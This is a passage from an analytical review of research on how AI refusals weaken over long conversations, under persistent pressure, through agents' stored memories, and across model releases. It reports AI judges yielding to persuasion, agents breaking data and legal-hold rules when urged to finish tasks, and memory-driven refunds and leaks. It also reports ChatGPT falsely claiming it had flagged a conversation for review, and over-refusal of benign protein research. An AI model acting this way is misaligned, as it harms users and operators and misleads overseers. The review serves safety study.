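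The study reports that an adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91% of verdicts, depending on the task. The researchers tried three persuaders on each item and counted a success if any of them changed the verdict, so these rates reflect repeated attempts. The averages in the table, 54.5% and 44.5%, are better estimates of what one persuader achieves.

The researchers also deliberately chose borderline items. When they repeated one safety task with an ordinary sample, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. At least one of the three adaptive persuaders still changed the verdict in about 70% of cases.

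When the judges changed a two-option verdict under pressure, they more often moved to the stricter answer, but when they changed a five-point rating, they more often moved to a more permissive one. Where a correct answer was available, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges and 70% of those under adaptive persuasion moved away from it. Some of this is unavoidable, because the challenger always argues against the first verdict, and a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts than incorrect ones to change.

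A model's consistency across fresh conversations poorly predicted whether it would keep its verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest verdicts, 2%, when the researchers only repeated the question, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. An operator who tests a guardrail by sending each case several times, as the two-time test requires, would not detect this weakness.

### Distance from the original instructions

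One proposed explanation for why refusals give way is that a longer conversation puts more text between the operator's instructions and the latest request, and models often use distant text poorly.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of long inputs without any user pressure. The researchers gave agents harmful tasks and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's summary, but only by half according to its results. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate.

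Length alone can therefore make a model refuse more or less often, depending on the model. The refusal rates are hard to interpret, though, because the agents also did worse on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on these fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the extra refusals. An agent that stops refusing harmful tasks but can no longer complete any task hasn't become much more dangerous.

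The study's evidence on distance comes from moving the padding. In the two models it compared, padding after the task reduced performance more than padding before it, which kept the task close to where the agent began to act. But the study measured how much of a harmful task the agents completed, which doesn't show that distance weakens refusals.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied how instructions fade. They told seven models to play fictional characters, such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds with them. At ten points, including the start, they asked the same safe and unsafe questions from XSTest. This applies the two-time test within a conversation, since only the history changes between points.

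As the conversations went on, the models stayed in character less and behaved more like models that had not been given a character. At the start, models playing a character were more willing to answer unsafe questions than models without one. They refused more of these questions as the conversation continued, approaching the refusal rate of models without a character, because the instruction that had loosened the guardrail lost its effect.

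The models drifted from their characters faster in conversations about practical tasks than in interviews about the character's own life, which kept bringing up the role. So drift depends on the content of the conversation as well as its length. Every conversation fit within the models' context windows, so the models still had access to their instructions.

If this result carries over to other instructions, the shop should worry more about its refund policy than about the model's refusal to help with serious crimes. The refund policy is an instruction given at the start of the conversation, like the vampire role, and may fade in the same way. The refusal to help with crimes comes mainly from training, and the models returned to their trained behavior. But the simulated users in the study weren't trying to get anything prohibited, so the result doesn't show that trained refusals hold up against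 someone who is.

Distance is also a weak explanation for failures in short conversations. The longest conversations in the persona study had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, or very roughly 600 to 1,100 per round. At that rate, 15 rounds would be 9,000 to 17,000 tokens, a length at which Hadeliya and colleagues saw at most the beginning of the changes in refusals.

### Earlier concessions and agreeableness

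A second proposed cause is that the model tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, which are part of its input. Once it has conceded something, later replies may build on the concession. If the shop's assistant has written that the customer "may have a good case", a refusal in the next message fits the conversation less well than it would have at the start.

Earlier concessions could plausibly make a model more likely to give way later, but the evidence is indirect. The closest result in *BLINDSPOT* is for gradual steering, in which the user moves towards the prohibited act in small steps. It succeeded in 20% of attacks on GPT-4o, compared with 22% for all attacks together and 28% for attacks that combined several tools. Small steps can work, but these figures don't show that earlier concessions are the reason.

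In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied how unsupported beliefs build up over 12 turns. Periodically bringing the model back to the facts lowered its endorsement of such beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, and a single safety instruction worked about as well. If distance from the instruction were the main problem, repeated reminders should have worked better than a single one, but 12 turns may be too few to show this, and the pilot used only nine simulated users.

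Researchers could test consistency directly by taking a conversation in which the model conceded something, replacing only that reply with a refusal of the same length, and sending the same next request. If the model complied more often after the concession than after the refusal, consistency would be the likely cause. None of these studies made that comparison.

There is better evidence for agreeableness, a tendency to give way because someone objects. In *Jagged Judges*, one turn of mild doubt with no new argument changed 14% of two-option verdicts. No model changed that many when the question was simply asked afresh. The study also cites earlier experiments in which asking "Are you sure?" once lowered models' accuracy by 5% to 25%, and research that traces this tendency to training on human preferences. The GPT-4o update showed how users' ratings can strengthen the tendency.

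But agreeableness doesn't explain everything either. Most of the judges' verdicts stayed the same through all ten mild objections, whereas a judge that gave in to any objection would have changed its verdict.

### When the pressure is to finish the job

Pressure on an agent can also come from its operator. Developers often tell agents to keep working until a task is complete, because this improves performance on long tasks. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what such instructions do when a rule makes the task impossible.

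In one of the three tasks, an agent has to shrink a store of records below a size limit, but it can't reach the limit without deleting records under a legal hold. In another, it has to release software without the required approval, and in the third, it has to send a partner a customer list that includes people whose data the company may not share. In all three, the agent can stop and report the problem.

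Across four models, the share of runs in which the agent broke a rule rose from 29.2% to 58.3% when it was told to finish and the instruction was repeated, up to six times, whenever it tried to stop. The one commercial model never broke a rule without the added instruction but did so in 27.1% of runs with it. Each reminder also gave the agent another chance to break the rule, so the higher rates don't establish that repeated pressure wore down its refusals.

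The researchers then added simulated users, who wrote to the agent whenever it finished a step or tried to stop. These results are for the three open-weight models.

| User, with the instruction to keep going | Share of runs in which the agent broke a rule |
|---|---|
| No user | 68.8% |
| Tells the agent that they trust it to handle things | 65.3% |
| Stays silent or just agrees | 47% to 49% |
| Asks whether the agent is sure, and why | 41.7% |

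When a user questioned each action, the violation rate fell almost to 38.9%, the rate without the instruction to keep going. What is said in a conversation can therefore strengthen a model's restraint as well as weaken it.

Lee and colleagues emphasize the questioning, but judging from their figures, it seems to account for only part of the drop. Violation rates were only about six percentage points higher with silent or merely agreeable users than with the questioning user. Every version with a user also required the agent to ask for approval before its first change to a file or database. This checkpoint didn't block violations, but it may have made the agent more careful. The gap of nearly 24 points between the trusting user and the questioning one is stronger evidence that the user's behavior matters, because both versions had the checkpoint. It could mean that questions help, that expressions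 of trust do harm, or both.

Telling agents to write down the reason for each decision can replace some of the questioning. In runs without a user, violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4% with this instruction. However, one model wrote down its reasons in every run and still broke the rules as often as before.

### What OpenAI has said about long conversations

Companies have far more long conversations to study than researchers do. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

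OpenAI's account is valuable evidence because it is unflattering and comes from the company that runs the system. However, OpenAI gave no failure rates by conversation length, and it didn't say how much of the problem arose simply because longer conversations contain more chances to fail. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the training's effect on its answers must be degrading.

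About a week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company later reported that an updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

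OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes further changes. The company trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up gradually, so that it treats an ordinary-looking request differently if earlier messages suggest danger. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes by another model about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can read these notes in later conversations, but OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

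| OpenAI's internal tests | Increase in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Increase in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. If the 50% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people with unsafe answers. The tests used deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites a warning from Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

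The two statements also describe different failures. In the 2025 example, ChatGPT detects the danger at first but later stops acting on it. The 2026 tests mostly measure whether it detects a danger that only becomes clear over time. A model could get better at this and still stop acting on dangers it detected earlier. To measure the 2025 failure, OpenAI would have to put the same clearly dangerous request at the beginning and end of long conversations and compare the answers.

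OpenAI reports little about false alarms. Users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries, which suggests that over-refusal didn't rise much. Reviewers, whom OpenAI doesn't describe, rated the summaries' factual accuracy at an average of 4.34 out of 5, so some contained mistakes. Such a mistake about a user could make ChatGPT too cautious in later conversations.

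### A million words with ChatGPT

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on it. Adler (2025) analyzed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words, with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

Adler analyzed ChatGPT's messages to Brooks using classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of the messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. These percentages come from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

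The classifiers kept flagging a conversation in which the model had stopped showing restraint. A classifier can be more resistant to pushback because the user can't argue with it and, if it reads only the message it is scoring, the user's earlier messages can't affect the score. *Jagged Judges* makes a similar point about judges, most of which give a single verdict and probably never receive an objection.

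A classifier that ignores the history has this protection, but it can't recognize a harmless-looking request that is dangerous because of what came before. OpenAI worked on this problem in 2026. Anthropic's newer classifiers read each answer together with the request, but the more of a conversation a classifier reads, the more of its input the user controls.

The Brooks case isn't good evidence that ChatGPT's restraint weakened during the conversation. The percentages don't compare early messages with late ones, and ChatGPT may have been too agreeable from the start. Brooks also wasn't trying to get past a refusal. OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

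Flagging a conversation also protects users only if something is done about the flag. Adler said that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", as Nolan reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (2025). Adler applied the classifiers afterwards, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations at the time. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him several times that it had flagged the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do.

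Adler recommends that chatbots encourage users to end long sessions and start new ones. A new conversation removes the accumulated history, so it should undo any weakening of refusals, unless the system carries memories between sessions. But someone who wants a prohibited answer can still keep opening new conversations until one of them produces it.

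## Agents whose stored experience weakens their refusals

Many agents keep notes on past tasks and carry them into new conversations. The notes are meant to help with later tasks, but they can also change what an agent refuses. This memory is separate from the safety lessons that some guardrails store.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe how such an agent works. After each task, it condenses what it did and the feedback it received into a short entry and stores the entry in a memory, M. When a new task x arrives, the agent retrieves the most relevant entries, M(x), and gives them to the model along with the task:

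y = π([x; M(x)])

Here π is the frozen model and y is its output. Only M changes over time.

### One refund lesson and two customers

Suppose a customer tells the online shop's agent that a $300 camera arrived six days ago with a cracked lens. The agent correctly grants a refund, the customer rates the agent highly, and the agent stores a note: "Customer was upset about a camera. Issuing a refund ended the complaint."

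The note is true, but it leaves out why the policy allowed the refund. Two months later, another customer wants to return a $300 camera after seven weeks. The agent searches its memory for similar cases and finds the note. The model's input now contains both the 30-day policy and an example of a refund that worked. If the agent grants this refund, it will probably get another high rating and store a second note, which will match the next late request even better than the first.

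*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors can spread through an agent's memory. A flawed record influences the agent's current task, and the agent stores the flawed result, which it then copies in later tasks. When the experimenters replaced the stored work with correct solutions to the same tasks, the agent immediately did better. However, they measured ordinary mistakes rather than broken rules.

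### A coding agent that stopped refusing

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested whether memories of ordinary work can weaken refusals. The researchers used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, to run SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws general strategies from its past attempts. The agent worked through 50 software problems three times and stored what it learned. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the memory. They also tried telling the agent that the memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself.

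| | No memory | With memory | With memory and the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Software problems solved | 46% | 60% | 60% |

Shao and colleagues report that refusals fell by 45%. This is the drop in percentage points, but the relative drop is about the same because the refusal rate started close to 100%. Refusals fell from 159 requests to 87, while successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack. The scoring scale has intermediate grades for irrelevant or incomplete code, so the agent probably tried to comply much more often than it succeeded.

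The prompt with the memory was also longer and included an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use them in the current task. Some of the fall could therefore come from that instruction or from the extra length. A test with the same instruction and unrelated notes would have helped to separate these causes.

An operator might keep the memory anyway because the agent solved seven more of the 50 problems with it (last row of the table). An operator who tracked only that number would see an improvement. The added instruction recovered some of the lost refusals without lowering the coding score, but the agent still refused far less often than it had without memory.

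### Service agents and the lure of a high rating

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past episodes, three successful and three unsuccessful, followed by a new request. In one case, the customer only asked what the exchange policy was, but the agent issued a refund because it had seen that refunds got high ratings.

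None of the seven models tested did anything unsafe without the episodes, but with them, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to treat the memories only as a reference reduced this to 51.4%.

Results varied widely by model and type of case. In one run that human judges also checked, the automatic judge marked 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 responses as unsafe, compared with 14 of GPT-5's. All seven models failed at least eight of the ten customer-service cases, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 failed none of the finance cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot in the chest, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services, even though its memory showed that such advice got low ratings.

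Shao and colleagues think obvious danger triggers a model's safety training more strongly. If so, memory is most likely to weaken low-stakes rules, such as a refund deadline. Training on users' ratings should also weaken these rules first.

These cases show that a bad set of memories can mislead a model, but they don't show how often an agent would collect such a set. The researchers chose the episodes, and the service agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90.

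In a further test, an agent started with no stored experience and built up its memory while handling 100 requests from a simulated customer. The researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

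This is almost the same as the invented camera case, except that the first refund was already a mistake. It also suggests that memory can change an agent faster than retraining can, since one stored episode can influence every later request that resembles it. An operator who tested only at round 50 would have seen no warning. But the evidence for a sudden change is thin, because it appears to come from a single run, and with only ten test requests, each one moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points.

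### Experience from harmless tasks

Zhao and colleagues used only harmless tasks to build their agents' memories, and no attacker wrote any of the entries.

The researchers compared two memory designs. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks and then stops learning. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons from the agent's successes and failures while it works. Both give the model the three most relevant entries at each step.

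The agents learned from ordinary web tasks or household chores in a simulator. The researchers then tested them on 100 harmful browser tasks (BrowserART), 657 risky web cases (part of Agent-SafetyBench) and 269 dangerous household instructions (SafeAgentBench). The table gives attack success rates before and after the agents received the fixed memory.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
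|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
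| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose. Some increases are small enough to be chance, such as six more browser tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 21 rose. The agents were already far from safe, so memory made an existing weakness worse.

With the design that keeps learning, the attack success rate rose early and stayed high. In a run of more than 800 steps, one model's rate went from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level. This change was much smaller than the collapse in the refund experiment.

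### Why harmless notes lead to harmful acts

Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the content of the notes, since an agent that has done only harmless tasks has many notes on how to get things done but none on when to stop. In one example, a household agent had stored the advice to find and activate key components, such as lights. When told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, it cited that advice and planned to carry out the request.

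Three annotators examined cases in which an agent had behaved safely without the notes and unsafely with them. They attributed most of these cases to the notes' emphasis on action. Sometimes a note recommended a step that was harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, as with the candle. In other cases, a general procedure such as "open, then place" was enough to lead the agent to act unsafely.

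Attack success also rose because some notes only helped the agent format its plan correctly, so it could complete a task it had previously attempted but failed. This accounted for 39% of the changed cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household test and 5% for GPT-4o on BrowserART. In these cases, the agent became more capable of harm but not necessarily more willing to do it, so the rise in attack success overstates how much the refusals weakened.

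The researchers tested whether longer prompts were the cause by removing the notes and padding the instructions to the same length. The table shows some of the results for the memory that keeps learning.

| Model and test | Before | With notes | With padding instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, BrowserART | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, BrowserART | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SafeAgentBench | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
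| Qwen3-235B, SafeAgentBench | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |

In the ten comparisons, padding changed the rate by at most 3.3 percentage points, while the notes raised it by 2.6 to 16 points. The added length therefore explains little of the effect in these agents. The agents also became less safe when they retrieved more notes at a time, even though every note was harmless.

### Adding refusals to the memory

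If agents refuse less because their memory is full of completed tasks, storing some refusals might help. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience. They varied whether the added experience showed the agent refusing, complying, or a mix of both.

When the agents remembered complying, attack success rose further. Remembered refusals largely prevented the rise, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks the agents had completed. But the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The researchers interpret this as over-refusal, though the agents could also have attempted some of those tasks and failed.

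Storing refusals in memory therefore doesn't simply restore the agent's original behavior. The shop's agent might store "I refused a refund for a camera" and then refuse a customer whose camera arrived broken. A more useful note would include both the seven-week delay that justified the refusal and the six-day case where a refund was right. Membrane, the guardrail that stores paired lessons about what to block and what to allow, uses this approach, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it for an agent's own memory.

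### Memories about the user

Assistants also store facts about the people they talk to. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how this affects their agreement with users. For two weeks, 38 people asked a chatbot their everyday questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without each person's history, and measured how often the answers avoided saying that the user had done something wrong.

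A condensed profile of the user raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout did become more agreeable when given either the full conversations or artificial ones unrelated to the user. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says this suggests that conversation length sometimes matters more than content.

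The study is good evidence that profiles can make some models more agreeable, but it didn't test refusals. A model that is too quick to take a user's side in a family argument may still refuse to help with a crime.

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests with and without memories of a fictional user's ordinary life, such as hobbies and work. They tried five memory systems with each model, and the attack success rate rose with memories in all 25 combinations. For GPT-4o, it rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system.

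The reported increases of 15.8% to 243.7% are relative. In absolute terms, they range from 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest relative increase, from 9% to 31%.

The researchers argue that memories make a harmful request seem to have an innocent purpose. In their example, an agent that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. To test this, they added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble or loneliness. Attack success rose mainly for harmful requests related to that theme, and stayed about the same or fell for unrelated ones. That pattern fits their explanation better than a general effect of having more memories.

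### Checking a memory before the agent reads it

In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose repairing bad experience when the agent retrieves it. A trained model examines each retrieved entry, its source and the current task, then estimates the risk that the entry will help an attack and the risk that it will make the legitimate task fail. If either risk is too high, a language model rewrites the entry and ExpGuard checks it again. ExpGuard withholds the entry from the agent if it is still too risky after a limited number of attempts.

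To train the risk model, the researchers run the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original entry and once with its advice neutralized. For the refund note, the agent would get the seven-week request with and without "issuing a refund ended the complaint". If it grants the refund only with the original note, the note probably caused the mistake, though ruling out chance requires repeated runs.

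Chen and colleagues tested ExpGuard against three kinds of attack on three sets of agent tasks. ExpGuard reduced attack success by 26 to 59 percentage points and raised the share of legitimate tasks completed by 22 to 46 points. In one test, attack success fell from 53.8% to 10.9% and task completion rose from 33.1% to 69.5%.

The checks added an average of 9.69 seconds and 1,598 tokens per task. These figures vary widely between tasks and don't include the repeated runs needed for training. PIGuard, a simpler classifier, added only 0.69 seconds and no tokens, but it stopped fewer attacks.

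The result also depends on where the operator sets the risk threshold. At a threshold of zero, ExpGuard withheld every entry, so no attack succeeded, but the agents completed only 11% to 13% of their legitimate tasks. At 0.99, 57% to 69% of attacks succeeded. Task completion was highest at thresholds between 0.07 and 0.10, where 13% to 19% of attacks still succeeded.

All of these tests used deliberately corrupted experience, so they don't show that ExpGuard can stop the drift caused by harmless notes. ExpGuard might catch the refund note through its estimate of task failure, but only if it was trained to count a late refund as a failure. If success meant a satisfied customer, the note would have counted as useful in training.

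### From research agents to products

Most of this evidence comes from research agents and simulated users, although several of the underlying models are commercial. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a product in everyday use. It tests eight memory designs for office assistants, as well as OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's computer with access to files and passwords. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files that it reads and writes itself.

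They saved copies of the memory at different stages and ran the same requests against each copy, without letting the agent store anything new. They also ran the requests without memory, to count only the violations that memory caused. This is the two-time test in which only the memory changes.

An earlier trial showed why such care is necessary. An agent's violations kept rising as it processed 1,867 emails from one Enron employee's mailbox, covering the months before the company collapsed. But violations also rose for an agent with no memory, because the later emails were more sensitive.

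In the controlled test, violations caused by memory generally became more common as the memory grew, in both the office assistants and OpenClaw. For OpenClaw, the researchers hid unique strings among the passwords and checked whether the agent exposed them. In one example, the agent writes a note on how to run a routine health check, then reveals passwords when it follows the note in a later session.

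These violations were leaks and other careless acts, so they don't show that OpenClaw refuses fewer harmful requests as its memory grows. Many of the test requests had caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

Chatbots with millions of users now store memories too. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that Claude keeps users' preferences and past interactions across sessions. None of these studies measured whether a chatbot's refusals weakened as it accumulated memories of real users. A company could measure this by running the two-time test on saved copies of its chatbot's memories of consenting users.

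## Changes in refusal from one model release to the next

Developers can also change refusals deliberately. They may make the next release more permissive if users stop using the model or complain that it refuses too much, and stricter if people abuse it. This is usually the slowest way for users to affect refusals, because they have to wait for the developer to act. It can happen even if the developer never trains directly on ratings.

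### What a refusal costs

A developer has more reason to cut refusals if refusals drive users away. Kireyev measured whether they do by using the randomness in models' answers as a natural experiment. A model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another, so chance partly decides which users get a refusal. In one set of logs, ten conversations began with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotizes another. The model refused nine times and answered once. Comparing many such conversations shows whether a refusal makes users less likely to send another message.

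Comparing all refused users with all the others would exaggerate the effect of refusals, because refusals are most common on risky prompts, and people who send those are less likely to continue anyway. In that comparison, Koala-13b users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. The gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev accounted for the prompts' content and risk. Unmeasured differences between prompts could still bias the results.

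The study covers 15 models, some in two sets of logs. Thirteen combinations of model and log set had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal cut the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these combinations and had no distinguishable effect in the other six. One of the larger drops, 13 points, was for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. That drop was substantial because only 36% to 41% of users wrote again even when the model didn't refuse.

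When users wrote again after a refusal, 58% of their next messages repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak tactics. Continuing the conversation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a user was satisfied.

The study's chat logs run from April 2023 to July 2025 and come from two free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The newest model in the logs, GPT-4.1 mini, showed almost no loss. The loss also fell across three versions of GPT-4, from 17 points to 13 and then 10. Developers may therefore lose fewer users to refusals than they once did, but the users and their prompts changed over the same period. The study measured only the next message, not whether people closed their accounts. It is good evidence that refusals have put some users off, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive is today.

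### Whether newer models refuse less

The most direct way to look for a change is to give old and new releases the same prompts. Ford, Van Doren and Dix did this in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), using 726 adversarial prompts, half of them text only and half with images. Professional testers wrote the prompts to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Other people then gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers from eight models were.

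| Older → newer model | Outright refusals in the newer model | Attack success rate, text only | Attack success rate, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | Fewer | 4% → 26% | 7% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | Fewer | Under 3% → 20% | Under 3% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | Slightly fewer | 63% → 60% | 72% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | More | 32% → 34% | 36% → 35% |

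The GPT and Claude results look like a clear loosening, but the size of the change is uncertain. Ford and colleagues state that attack success for GPT models rose by 8% overall and fell by 4% on text prompts, but their rates for each release, shown in the table, imply a rise of about 21 percentage points on both kinds of prompt. Also, 17 people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, so some of the difference could come from how strict the raters were.

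The monitoring project by Dai and colleagues, which asks models to repeat Wikipedia pages, also found fewer refusals in a newer model, but nearly all of the difference came from refusals that cited the page's length. In summer 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals and GPT-5 in 5.2%. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%.

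Length may not have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 refused one page as too long but repeated more than 380 longer ones. The count also leaves out replies that changed or omitted text without openly refusing, which the researchers describe as increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. Refusals may therefore have fallen partly because the model declines less openly.

A May 2026 audit found much less change. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights on their own computers, so no company's filter could affect the results. On a hate speech test, the false-alarm rate rose only from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models kept a low false-alarm rate throughout.

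Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusals are more stable within a family of models than between families. But they compared so few generations that the difference between the Llama and Qwen families was not statistically significant. The models were also small, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

The audit gives another reason not to treat fewer refusals as a sign of danger. Across the 21 models, the false-alarm rate was almost uncorrelated with harmful compliance (−0.03). In another test, Airavata refused 41% of permitted prompts but gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of permitted prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful ones.

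### A Claude release that refused more

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found a large change in the opposite direction. They gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein research, arranged in 47 sets of three. The requests in a set describe nearly the same task but involve different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a bacterial toxin (dual-use, meaning that the work could serve either research or harm).

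The researchers sent each request to each model five times. Three of the models were successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Release | Benign requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Dual-use requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |

When each request is scored by the majority of its five answers, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same requests. Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, of which 21 were benign and two were borderline. Chance can't explain such a one-sided change. Among the individual answers, 112 changed to a refusal between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and one changed the other way.

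Weidener and colleagues subtract a model's refusal rate on benign requests from its refusal rate on dual-use requests to measure how well it tells them apart. The difference fell from 67 percentage points for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to 23 for Opus 4.7. They call this a regression because refusals of legitimate research more than doubled while the model got no better at catching dangerous requests.

The stricter version clearly hinders researchers, but the benchmark couldn't have detected much benefit. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request and all 15 requests in a separate set designed to be clearly harmful, so later versions had no room to improve. The stricter version might also be harder to jailbreak, which the benchmark doesn't test.

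The change may have come from a content filter rather than the model's trained refusals. In a follow-up test that included Opus 4.7, a content filter produced the overwhelming majority of refusals from Anthropic's models. The researchers therefore treat their results as describing the whole service, including any filters, rather than the model alone. Anthropic could have produced the same pattern by adding a classifier or lowering a threshold.

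One suggested explanation is that training on human preferences can make models too cautious, but this fits poorly if a filter produced most of the refusals. Whatever the cause, the result shows that successive releases don't always become more permissive.

### Why a refusal rate doesn't reveal the cause

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways its overall refusal rate could fall from 18% to 14%.

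| What changed | Prohibited requests refused | Permitted requests refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 18% |
| The new release makes fewer mistaken refusals | 90 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 14% |
| The new release lets more prohibited requests through | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 14% |
| The model is the same, but users send fewer prohibited requests | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 14% |

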